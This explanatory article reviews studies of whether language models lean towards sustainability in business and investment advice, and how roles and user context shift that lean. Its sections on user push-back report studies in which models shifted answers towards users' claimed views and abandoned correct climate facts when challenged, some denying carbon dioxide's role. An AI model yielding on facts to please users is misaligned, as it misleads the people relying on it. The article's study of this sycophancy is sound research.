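Private investors can follow their own conscience because, unlike fund managers, they invest their own money. Li and Yu took their questions for private investors from *Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed American clients of Vanguard. Li and Yu describe six waves of this survey, but sixteen waves included the ESG questions, from June 2021 to December 2023, and drew about 30,000 responses.

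On average, the investors expected the American stock market to return 7.13 per cent a year over ten years and ESG investments to return 5.20 per cent. The models' estimates were 6.80 and 6.60 per cent. On $1 billion, ESG investments would return about $19 million less than the market in the first year by the investors' estimates, and $2 million less by the models'.

Some very pessimistic investors pulled down the investors' average forecast. In a tenth of the responses, investors expected ESG investments to trail the market by at least 6.5 percentage points a year, but the median shortfall was 1 point. Among the eleven models that gave figures, it was 0.35 points. The models were therefore still more optimistic than the investors when medians are compared, but by less than 1 point instead of nearly 2.

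Like the private investors, most models expected ESG investments to trail the market. Seven of the eleven gave this answer, GPT-4o expected no difference, and only GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash expected ESG investments to do better. When answering as fund managers, the same models had all predicted that good ES performers would outperform. The human groups differed in the same way, with professionals optimistic and private investors pessimistic. The two surveys used different questions and different roles, so it is unclear which changed the models' answers.

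When asked for the most important reason to invest in ESG portfolios, 48 per cent of the investors chose "no specific reason". Another 24 per cent chose "it's the right thing to do", 22 per cent chose protection against climate risk, and 6 per cent chose higher returns. The models never chose "no specific reason" or higher returns. On average, they chose "it's the right thing to do" 61 per cent of the time and protection against climate risk 39 per cent of the time.

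That average mostly reflects differences between models. Six chose the ethical reason every time, four chose climate risk every time, and only GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave some of each. All the models described themselves as very or extremely concerned about climate change in every run, compared with 49 per cent of the investors.

Vanguard's clients are not typical of the American public. Those who responded were 63 on average, mostly men, and had about $684,000 invested with the company. The models were told only that they were retail investors based in the United States. Age can't explain the difference in expected returns, because young and old investors were almost equally pessimistic. It may explain part of the difference in motives, since investors aged 40 or under were less likely to say they saw no reason for ESG investing, though 38 per cent of them still did.

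An ethical motive is also weak evidence of what someone will do with their money. Giglio and colleagues could see the respondents' portfolios, and only 3.4 per cent owned any ESG funds. Among respondents whose main motive was ethical, 11 per cent of those who expected ESG funds to beat the market by more than half a percentage point owned some, compared with only 4 per cent of those who expected the funds to trail by more than half a point. A model has no portfolio, so researchers can't make the same comparison when it says ESG investing is the right thing to do.

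### A hundred runs are not a hundred investors

Li and Yu emphasise that the models' views are more uniform than people's. Part of this uniformity comes from running each model 100 times at a temperature of 0 or with similar settings, whereas the 509 managers differed in training, clients and experience.

In survey statistics, n answers from the same source with a correlation of ρ between them carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and all 1,200 runs of the twelve models are equivalent to about 13. Even 13 is an overestimate, because five of the models are from OpenAI and probably share a good deal of training.

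Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of one model's answer to one prompt, but they don't show whether another model, or the same model given a reworded question, would answer the same way. The often large differences between models are therefore a better guide to uncertainty than the tiny differences between runs. Models' average materiality ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.62, and the models were divided between three answers on sacrificing returns.

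### The German public

Kunkel and colleagues compared 31 models with the general public, using a representative sample of German adults. The survey's feelings score measures emotional concern, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. Its beliefs score measures views on environmental issues, such as whether growth has natural limits, but not factual knowledge.

Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the German average on both scores, four scored below it on both, and eight were split. In a random group of Germans, about as many people should be below average on both scores as above. The imbalance is good evidence that the models lean toward sustainability, but the lean is moderate, since 22 of them were within one standard deviation of the average and gave answers that would be unremarkable from a German citizen.

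Kunkel and colleagues also compared the models with five types of respondent that earlier research had identified in the German population. All the models were closer to the three types that take environmental problems seriously than to the two that oppose environmental policy. The researchers found no systematic link between a model's scores and its size, age or country of origin. They also calculated how much carbon dioxide each model's advice on matters such as heating, diet and travel would save, and the two Grok models, from Elon Musk's company xAI, again ranked low.

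The models' scores are harder to interpret because some of the survey's statements are partly factual, such as that climate change threatens livelihoods in Germany or that people greatly exaggerate its consequences. The models had instructions to judge statements by the best information available to them, so a well-informed model could score higher than the average citizen without caring more about the environment. The instructions also mentioned that the user lived in a large German city, while the benchmark covers the whole country.

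There are no public answers to compare with the models' answers on the price of carbon. Kunkel and colleagues wrote these questions themselves and judged the results against official damage estimates and market prices. Most models gave prices well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300 a tonne. The agency discounts future harm by 1 per cent a year, so harm a century from now counts for a little over a third as much as the same harm today. A higher discount rate would produce a lower estimate.

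Eleven models gave carbon prices of up to about €100 a tonne, roughly in line with the price of European emission permits. At the garden furniture firm, the cleaner steel costs an extra €100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. A model with a carbon price below €100 would value the avoided emissions at less than this extra cost, so its advice would be greener than its stated values if it still recommended the cleaner supplier.

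The models were much less consistent about other pollutants. Their answers for nitrogen and phosphorus ranged from a few euros to thousands, while the agency's averages are about €107,000 and €93,000 respectively. The willingness-to-pay answers also correlated only weakly with the models' attitudes, so a high environmental score is a poor predictor of the price a model would put on pollution.

A model can give greener answers than the public and still predict the public's views accurately. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested models against a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. People tend to underestimate how many of their fellow citizens support climate action, and the models predicted the size of this error from information about each country. Asking a chatbot to predict customers' views on sustainability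 therefore tests something different from asking for its own answers.

Models and people can also rank aspects of sustainability differently. In Warwick Business School's comparison, Gemini's ranking of 23 sustainability concepts was closest to that of Indian business respondents, with a correlation of 0.73, while ChatGPT's was closest to that of people from charities and other non-governmental organisations (0.76). Copilot's ranking was negatively correlated with that of public-sector respondents (−0.31). No chatbot was closest to every group. Because all 23 concepts were about sustainability, the comparison can't show whether the chatbots value sustainability as a whole more than the respondents did.

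### Choices instead of opinions

A model's opinions may not predict the choices it makes when completing a task. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 everyday tasks to six models and 100 American crowdworkers. On every task, including a choice between flights with different carbon emissions, at least some of the models differed significantly from the crowdworkers, and on 21 tasks all six did.

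The models were not always more willing than people to pay extra. Three-quarters of the crowdworkers bought a fruit basket at a farmers' market for 11 per cent more than a chain store charged, but most of the models rarely did. The researchers treated this task as a test of financial priorities, not environmentalism, so it does not show which group was greener. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

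Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, examined the link between stated preferences and behaviour more systematically. They gave models 24 characters, some more concerned about the environment than others, and measured their preferences with 15 standard tests. The models then played three games in which their own gain could conflict with other players' gains or with the environment. The measured preferences did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Behaviour in one game did help to predict behaviour in another, so the models' choices followed a pattern that the standard tests had partly missed.

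A model may also pay more for sustainability because it pays more for everything. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had models choose between travel options and estimated how much they would pay for each feature. The method divides a feature's effect on the choices by the effect of one extra unit of price, so a sea view that makes a room as much more attractive as a €30 discount would is worth €30. For the larger models, the results were generally higher than estimates for people.

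None of the comparisons with investors or the German public included a check of this kind. For the two steel quotes, a researcher could replace the lower emissions with another benefit, such as faster delivery, and see whether the chatbot still recommends paying the extra €40,000. If it does, it may be giving too little weight to price regardless of the benefit.

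## Does the tilt hold when the role, the context or the user changes?

People who consult a chatbot at work usually mention their job, describe their company or hint at what they already think. Any of these details can change the high ratings that models give sustainability by default. In one experiment, a few sentences about a company's culture changed the ratings more than switching to another developer's model did.

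### Employees of four kinds of company

After collecting the default ratings, Ontrup and colleagues gave the same five models both questionnaires again, this time asking them to answer as employees of an organisation with one of four cultures. The cultures come from the Competing Values Framework, a 1981 scheme that sorts organisations by whether they focus inward or outward and whether they value flexibility or stability.

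| Culture | Focus | Values | What the prompt told the model to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clan | Inward | Flexibility | Cooperation, teamwork, trust, care for employees |
| Adhocracy | Outward | Flexibility | Innovation, autonomy, risk-taking, creativity |
| Market | Outward | Stability | Achievement, performance, work pressure, goals |
| Hierarchy | Inward | Stability | Structure, clear roles, ethical aspects, safety, control |

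Agreement that social responsibility and profit can be compatible was highest when the models played clan employees and lowest when they played market employees. LLaMA almost always chose "strongly agree" without a role, but with one it rated the two as compatible only in a clan culture. Mistral rated them as compatible in clan and adhocracy cultures but not in the other two.

Environmental work with suppliers and customers also got lower ratings under the market culture than under the clan culture. LLaMA's ratings again changed the most. They stayed high for employees in the clan and hierarchy cultures but fell substantially for those in the other two.

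For all five measures, the test statistic for differences between cultures was about 8 to 40 times the statistic for differences between models. These statistics do not directly measure effect size, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that how a company describes itself matters more than which of these five models it uses.

In one result that went the other way, market employees agreed much more than the others that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do. Ontrup and colleagues suggest that a model playing a performance-focused employee may treat ethics as a means to competitive success. If so, market employees should also have been the most confident that responsibility and profit go together, but they were the least confident. The hierarchy result is also puzzling, because that prompt was the only one to mention ethics, yet it produced much less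 agreement than the market prompt.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. The paper also reports the same test statistic, 357.69, for two different effects on the stockholder statement, which looks like a copying mistake.

Reliability is a more general problem. The table shows Cronbach's alpha, which measures consistency, in each condition. A dash means the paper gives no value.

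| Condition | Ethics: profit | Ethics: long-term gains | Ethics: short-term gains | Work with suppliers | Work with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Clan | 0.68 | 0.53 | – | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Adhocracy | 0.46 | 0.19 | – | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Market | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Hierarchy | 0.03 | −0.56 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Alpha is negative when answers to statements about the same attitude tend to move in opposite directions. The alpha of −0.56 for hierarchy employees means that the six statements about long-term gains did not measure a single attitude. The surprising rise under the market culture was in one of these six statements. Their alpha in that condition was −0.08, so the rise is weak evidence of how market employees would have rated the other five.

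Alpha can be low because answers are erratic, but it also falls when everyone gives nearly the same answer, since the index depends on differences between respondents. The second cause may explain the low values for clan employees on the supply-chain questionnaire, where ratings were high and had little room to vary.

The prompts also told the models what to reflect in their answers, so a lower rating from a model playing an employee of a market-culture company shows that it followed its instructions, not that it described such companies correctly. Ontrup and colleagues cite research on real companies that found no relation between market culture and environmental performance, so the models may have been reproducing a stereotype.

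### "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO"

Kunkel and colleagues tested three newer models, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with six professional roles: sustainability manager, chief financial officer (CFO), advocate at a non-governmental organisation (NGO), economically liberal politician, start-up founder and scientist. One version of the prompt gave the role to the model ("You are the CFO of a large corporation"). In the other, the user claimed the role ("I am the CFO of a large corporation"). The second version tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's apparent beliefs.

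The researchers plotted a model's scores for environmental feelings and beliefs, both from 0 to 10, as a point on a chart and measured how far a role moved that point. If the scores change from (f₀, b₀) to (f, b), the distance is √((f − f₀)² + (b − b₀)²). For example, a role that lowers feelings from 8.0 to 6.8 and beliefs from 7.5 to 5.9 produces a shift of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 points.

The first two columns of figures give the average shift across all six roles, not the shift for the CFO alone. The last column gives the distance between the average positions under "You are" and "I am".

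| Model | Shift under "You are …" | Shift under "I am …" | Distance between average positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

A shift of two points is large, given that the default scores of all 31 models in the study lay between 6 and 10. Grok shifted more than any other model when it was given a role, and Claude shifted most when the user claimed one. Claude was also the only model that reacted more strongly to the user's role than to its own. GPT-5.2 shifted least in both cases.

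These distances don't show direction, so a high figure could mean that a model became greener, less green, or greener in some roles and less green in others. Kunkel and colleagues report that the NGO role raised both scores in all three models, while the economically liberal politician role tended to lower them. In the CFO and start-up founder roles, the models stayed closer to their default answers, though their scores were often somewhat lower. The CFO prompt therefore probably moved the models less than the averages in the table, and it seems to have weakened their lean without reversing it.

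The researchers read the last column as showing that GPT-5.2 is least affected by whether the role belongs to the model or the user. The other columns make this doubtful, since its average shift was 1.28 points in one case and 0.74 in the other. A model's average position can stay the same however large the shifts are, because a rise under the NGO role can cancel out a fall under the politician role.

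Some of the shifts under "I am" may not be sycophancy. Several of the survey's statements are in the first person, such as "It makes me happy when people simply try out sustainable lifestyles." If a user writes "I am the CFO of a large corporation", a model could reasonably take "me" to be the CFO and estimate how a CFO would answer. Other statements are about the world, and the user's job should not change the model's answers to those. The distances combine both kinds of statement, so they measure how much a model adapts but not how often it is wrong to adapt.

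In a further test, the user described views typical of one of five groups in the German population, from committed environmentalists to opponents of climate policy. The researchers measured the distance between the model's scores and that group's actual survey scores. Grok came closest, with an average distance of 1.95, followed by Claude (2.25) and GPT-5.2 (2.29). Descriptions of the two opposing groups lowered the models' scores for feelings but not necessarily for beliefs. A company that uses a model to stand in for sceptical customers could therefore get answers far from those customers' views.

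### Taking the investor role away

Li and Yu removed the role instructions for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo to test whether the investor roles had caused the tilt. The table compares the four models' average answers.

| Measure | With investor role | Without role |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of ES performance among six sources of value (6 = least important) | 4.53 | 3.60 |
| Materiality of ES issues (0–4) | 2.75 | 2.93 |
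| Expected returns of good ES performers (−2 to +2) | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| Expected returns of bad ES performers (−2 to +2) | −1.27 | −1.48 |
| Expected annual return of ESG investments compared with the market | −0.10 points | +0.16 points |
| Would accept a sacrifice of 1–10 basis points | 53% | 49% |
| Main motive is "the right thing to do" | 59% | 56% |

Li and Yu conclude that the preference for ESG became even stronger without a role, which is true of the first five measures. The change in rank is the most striking, because ES performance came to rank equal to corporate culture and close to operational performance, whose rank worsened from 2.53 to 3.35. Capital structure was last or almost last in both versions, so its low position can't explain the change.

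Without a role, the models became more confident that sustainability pays, but they were no more willing to give up returns for it, and their moral motive was no stronger. The investor role seems to have moderated their factual beliefs and left their value judgements almost unchanged.

The check removed the instruction that assigned the role, but that instruction also told the models to answer as if in a particular period, such as November 2023 to February 2024, so the date may have changed as well as the identity. Some questions still referred to "your investment universe", which suggests that the model is an investor even without an assigned role. The check also left out GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, and every model from other developers.

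Even so, the result fits Kunkel and colleagues' finding with the CFO role that a financial job title tends to make answers somewhat less green. A purchasing manager who pastes two steel quotes into a chatbot with no introduction may therefore get greener advice than one who first tells it to answer as a finance chief.

### When context makes little difference

Models are easier to sway on some business questions than on others. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports tests of ChatGPT, Claude and other models on seven strategic choices. The models mostly favored differentiation (offering something distinctive) over competing with a standard product, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term strategies. Levina writes that across thousands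 of simulations the models almost uniformly picked the same trendy strategies regardless of context, a pattern the researchers call "trendslop".

None of the seven choices was about sustainability, so the study is not evidence of a pro-sustainability tilt. But a model that favours whatever is fashionable in management writing might also favour sustainability where that is fashionable. The preference for long-term strategies could have a similar effect, since companies often present environmental spending as a long-term investment. Both links are guesses that the study did not test.

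Detailed descriptions of a company reduced these preferences only modestly, according to a summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. This seems to conflict with the large effects of the culture prompts, perhaps because Ontrup and colleagues told the models which values to express, whereas a model has to infer what a company description implies. If so, a statement such as "We buy the cheapest lawful steel" would change a chatbot's advice more than three pages about thin margins and rising debt. But the two studies also used different models, questions and answer formats, so a direct comparison would require testing both kinds of prompt on the same model.

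The same summary advises executives to treat a recommendation to mix both strategies as a warning sign, and to work out the risks and benefits of each option separately. In the steel question, a chatbot could recommend such a mix by suggesting that the furniture firm split the order equally between the two suppliers. If prices and emissions scale with the size of the order, the firm would pay an extra €20,000 and avoid 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is still €100 a tonne. This moderate-sounding compromise leaves open whether that price is worth paying.

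### When the user disagrees

The experiments with roles mostly measured attitudes, which have no correct answer. UNESCO and University College London (UCL) tested models on facts. They presented their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. The study covered up to 33 models, nine climate and environmental datasets and 13 languages (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*).

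*AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some ended up denying that climate change is mainly due to carbon dioxide. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that the models were 90 per cent accurate on neutral questions. If they started near that level in this test, a fall of 31 to 35 points means they abandoned between 34 and 39 per cent of their correct answers. Disagreement alone would then have overturned between a quarter and a third of their correct answers, before the user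 had offered any evidence, real or invented.

The models had good initial knowledge, and the best answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style questions correctly. They did worse at reasoning. Even the strongest were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time when judging whether evidence supported a scientific claim. Average accuracy also fell from 88.6 per cent in English to 78.3 per cent in Swahili.

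The weakest results came from questions about whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. The researchers checked 656 policy questions against En-ROADS, a simulator of how policies affect emissions and warming. On the questions about combined policies, the models averaged 33.8 per cent, while guessing among the three answers would give 33.3 per cent. Many company decisions are more like these questions than like a textbook quiz. For instance, whether cleaner steel is worth buying may depend on what else the firm is doing to cut emissions.

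*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) quotes UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, as saying models are pushed to match users' preferences "instead of sticking up for the facts". The reported examples involve users who deny climate science, but models could also yield to users who favour sustainability. Kunkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which models understated or overstated the effects of climate change depending on who was asking. A model might therefore tell an enthusiastic sustainability manager that a programme will achieve more than it can.

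These results also show why less green advice is not always more accurate. Suppose the purchasing manager replies to the chatbot's recommendation with "We only care about price." That is a new aim, so the chatbot should switch to the cheaper steel. If the manager instead writes "I don't think carbon dioxide affects the climate," the facts haven't changed, and if the chatbot agrees, its advice becomes less green because it has made a factual error.

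## Why do models rate sustainability highly?

No one seems to have tested why models rate sustainability highly. Ontrup and colleagues attribute the high ratings to training data, because they suspect that business literature and company communications increasingly promote sustainability. Li and Yu also suspect the influence of the people who rate answers during post-training. Both groups infer their explanations from how developers generally train models. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with company sustainability reports and one without, and give both the same questionnaire.

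Models' high ratings of sustainability could come from pretraining text, the example answers and rankings used in post-training, principles that developers write for their models, a general tendency to favor whatever sounds good in business writing, or accurate knowledge of environmental harm. Several of these could contribute. The closest available evidence comes from research on politics and values in language models, much of it on small models with public training data.

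### The text models learn from

If most pretraining texts about company recycling programmes praise them, praise becomes the most likely continuation. Companies write many of these texts and have little reason to publish accounts of programmes that lost money.

Suppose 100 companies start a green programme and half succeed. If companies write about 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, the web gains 40 success stories and 5 failure stories. A model trained on these stories would learn from data in which 89 per cent of programmes succeed, even though the true rate is 50 per cent and every story is accurate. These percentages are invented. The real ones are unknown because researchers who audit training data have counted political opinions, not failed programmes.

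*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the public training data of several open models, including the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI. It used a language model to label whether texts supported or opposed eight policies, including more environmental protection, defined as climate action, green energy and the regulation of emissions. The table counts the texts that supported or opposed more environmental protection.

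| Training data | Stage | For | Against | Texts for per text against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (OLMo 2) | Pretraining | 1,513 | 376 | 4.0 |
| Dolmino (OLMo 2) | Late pretraining | 2,664 | 558 | 4.8 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 839 | 217 | 3.9 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 1,061 | 313 | 3.4 |
| Example answers (OLMo 2) | Post-training | 304 | 9 | 33.8 |
| Ranked answers (OLMo 2) | Post-training | 1,312 | 73 | 18.0 |

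In all four pretraining collections, opinion was more one-sided on environmental protection than on any of the other seven policies, which included welfare, migration and civil rights. The imbalance was much larger in the post-training data. For the newer OLMo 3, however, the example answers were significantly more one-sided on the environment than the pretraining text, but the ranked answers were not.

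The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting advice applications. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using different wordings and instructions. For each policy, they scored the data as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of supporting texts and O the number of opposing ones. Dolma's score for environmental protection is (1,513 − 376) / 1,889, or 0.60. They also scored the models' answers from −1 to 1. Across the eight policies, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88.

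This evidence is limited because each correlation rests on only eight points. The pretraining collections are also so similar that a model's views would probably match those in a collection it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause.

They also found that OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction on every policy before and after post-training, so its support for environmental protection probably began in pretraining. By contrast, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that models were further to the right after pretraining alone and moved left during tuning. The two findings concern different models, so both could be correct.

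Supporting environmental policy is also different from believing that green business is profitable. People often argue for a limit on emissions because they think companies won't cut them voluntarily, which implies that cutting them costs money. A model that learned this argument might tell the garden furniture firm that cleaner steel is worth paying for, but the argument wouldn't lead it to predict a profit. The audit therefore does more to explain why models value environmental protection than why they expect it to raise returns. To explain that expectation, researchers would need to count the claims about costs and profits in business texts.

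### Example answers and rankings

Post-training could strengthen a lean from pretraining or create one of its own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for how a reward model changes a chatbot's answers:

P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

P is the probability of answer y to question x, r is the reward model's score for that answer, β sets how much the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model would recommend the cleaner steel three times as often as the cheaper steel, and the reward model scores the cleaner recommendation one point higher. If β is 1, the odds rise from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and the probability rises from 75 to 89 per cent. A base model with no preference would reach the same odds if the reward gap were about 2.1 points. The finished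 chatbot would answer the same way in both cases, so the stage that produced the preference can't be identified from a questionnaire.

Reward models are themselves built from pretrained language models, which makes the stages even harder to separate. Christian and colleagues examined which one-word answers reward models scored highest for the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

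The researchers then trained their own reward models and tracked the difference, which narrowed only during the first third of training. Offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap with Qwen. The study did not cover the environment, but it shows that preferences that seem to come from the raters may partly come from pretraining.

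The example answers used in post-training seem to have more influence than the rankings. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two popular collections and checked their answers to 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training. Models trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, became more neutral. Models trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, became more supportive. These shifts matched the data, in which 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca texts were supportive. Both collections were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the values the models expressed.

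Bhatia and colleagues next trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers ranked using ratings from an AI. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed under three training methods. PPO uses a separate reward model, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |
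| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for abortion, but a shift of 20 or 27 percentage points on climate change is substantial. Nearly all of that shift came from answers that had been neutral. Under DPO, the neutral answers moved towards opposition instead, which rose by 10 points. All three methods used the same ratings, so the raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation.

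The preferred and rejected answers in such collections differ mostly in length, tone and style, and seldom in which side they take. Raters are therefore less likely to push models towards sustainability by consistently choosing the greener answer. Li and Yu note that many raters come from the technology industry and may share its progressive views, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged the risk of bias among raters. But raters' politics can affect a model only if the answers they compare differ politically.

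Even so, a modest imbalance in post-training data can have a large effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently, and built 11 training datasets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

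To measure the result, they counted the questions on which the model sided with either group and calculated the first group's share. If 70 per cent of the training answers came from Democrats and the model then sided with Democrats 85 per cent of the time, it would have amplified the imbalance by 15 points. All five training sequences they tried amplified the imbalance on reworded questions from the training data. On new questions, the models also moved towards the majority in the data, but by less.

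The researchers changed only the data's balance, so their result is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between data and answers would be. They did not test environmental questions separately. If models also amplify imbalances in data about sustainability, the effect could only be small for OLMo 2's example answers, where the imbalance is already 34 to 1. It could be much larger if post-training data had a balance similar to the 4 to 1 found in pretraining text.

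Liu and colleagues also found that models amplified the imbalance much less when they reasoned before answering. The models that Ontrup and colleagues tested gave their ratings without reasoning first, so they may lean less toward sustainability when they do reason, but nobody has tested this.

The most direct evidence linking reward models to climate views is a 2024 experiment by Fulay and colleagues, which used models that are now very old. They had three reward models score 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models had learned from ordinary preference data, and all three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. This preference was among the strongest on climate change, but on taxes the models favoured right-leaning statements. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently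 favour the opinions of some social groups over those of others, and that these patterns are similar across models. This similarity could give chatbots from competing companies similar views.

Raters may also give models a pro-sustainability lean without caring about the environment themselves. Kunkel and colleagues cite research showing that human judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model that has learned to please could infer from a questionnaire on ethics or sustainability that the person asking cares about these subjects, and answer accordingly. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) makes this argument about political tests. In that study, models received the same questions with no introduction, from a user claiming to be a progressive Democrat, and from a user claiming to be a conservative Republican. A similar test on business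 questions could have the user claim to be a sustainability researcher in one version and a bank's credit analyst in another.

### Principles that developers write

Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish documents on how their models should behave. Such a document can influence which example answers a company writes and how its raters judge them. It can affect advice about the environment without mentioning the environment. An instruction to consider harm to outsiders could lead a chatbot to mention the emissions from making steel. An instruction to stay neutral on contested questions could restrain the chatbot, but only if it treats the choice between the two steel suppliers as contested rather than as ordinary good practice.

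If written principles were a major cause, models from companies with different principles should give different ratings, and a company's models should change after it revises its principles. There is little evidence of either. The Grok models' low scores in the survey by Kunkel and colleagues suggest that xAI's choices matter, but those choices include training data and tuning methods as well as any written principles. Across all 31 models, the researchers found no systematic link between a model's answers and its family.

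Models from one company can also disagree, as the three Claude models in Li and Yu's study did when ranking environmental and social performance. Anthropic's principles could explain this only if the company had changed them between releases, or if the models had learned them to different degrees.

Li and Yu suggest that developers in different countries follow broadly similar principles. This is possible but hard to test with surveys, because a cause that affects every model equally leaves no differences to compare. A company could test it by training two copies of a model under different principles and asking both the same business questions. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

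### What sounds good in business writing

A model might rate sustainability highly because it is one of the terms that business writing favours. Terms such as "partnership", "innovation" and "long-term value" look better in an annual report than "cheaper tubing" or "less debt". If this explanation is right, the model should favour other admired ideas just as much, and its preference for sustainability should weaken when the alternative sounds equally good.

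The "trendslop" experiments, in which models kept recommending fashionable strategies, fit the first prediction. Models also rank capital structure low, which fits because few people write inspiring articles about it, even though too much debt can bankrupt a company.

Post-training could encourage models to rate sustainability highly. Since preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style, a model may learn that a constructive, confident tone earns a high score. A description of a company's recycling programme easily becomes an endorsement when it is written in a constructive tone. Training on the supportive answers in the Alpaca dataset could have a similar effect, whatever the topic.

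LLaMA and DeepSeek do not fit this explanation well, because their answers agreed with the statement that nothing else matters if the stockholders are unhappy, which would reflect very badly on a company if it appeared in an annual report.

The prices that models put on carbon dioxide also fit poorly with the explanation that models mainly give answers that sound good. A high price sounds more responsible than a low one, and a model answering a survey doesn't have to pay the price it names, but most models named prices well below the German government's estimate of the damage from emissions.

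### Accurate knowledge of environmental harm

A model may also rate sustainability highly because its view of the environment is accurate. Kunkel and colleagues consider the models' attitudes largely in line with the scientific consensus. In the UNESCO tests, models showed good basic knowledge of climate science.

Four of the largest models, GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude, scored particularly high on environmental beliefs but rather low on feelings. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that knows a lot about environmental problems but doesn't sound upset about them. However, the beliefs score also reflects value judgements, such as the view that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment.

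Accurate knowledge of environmental harm does not explain a belief that green projects are profitable. The German Environment Agency estimates that each tonne of carbon dioxide does €300 of damage, so the 400 tonnes that the furniture firm could avoid would do €120,000. The cleaner steel costs an extra €40,000, so the world as a whole would gain if the firm bought it. But the benefit would be spread over billions of people, and the firm would get almost none of it. A chatbot that says the purchase prevents more damage than it costs is reporting the agency's estimate correctly. To add that the purchase will pay for itself, it needs separate evidence, for example that customers will pay more for the furniture.

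Models may blur this distinction because their training text does. Li and Yu point out that news stories, scientific assessments and policy documents often stress the long-term financial damage from environmental decline. A model could infer that a company's environmental performance also matters a great deal to its value. The inference is unreliable, since a flood does as much damage to a low-emission factory as to the high-emission one next door.

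The experiment by Fulay and colleagues is an early, indirect test of whether training models for truthfulness makes them favor sustainability. They trained 12 reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of the Pythia model and four datasets of true and false statements. Although they had removed explicitly political material from the data, 11 of the 12 models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores.

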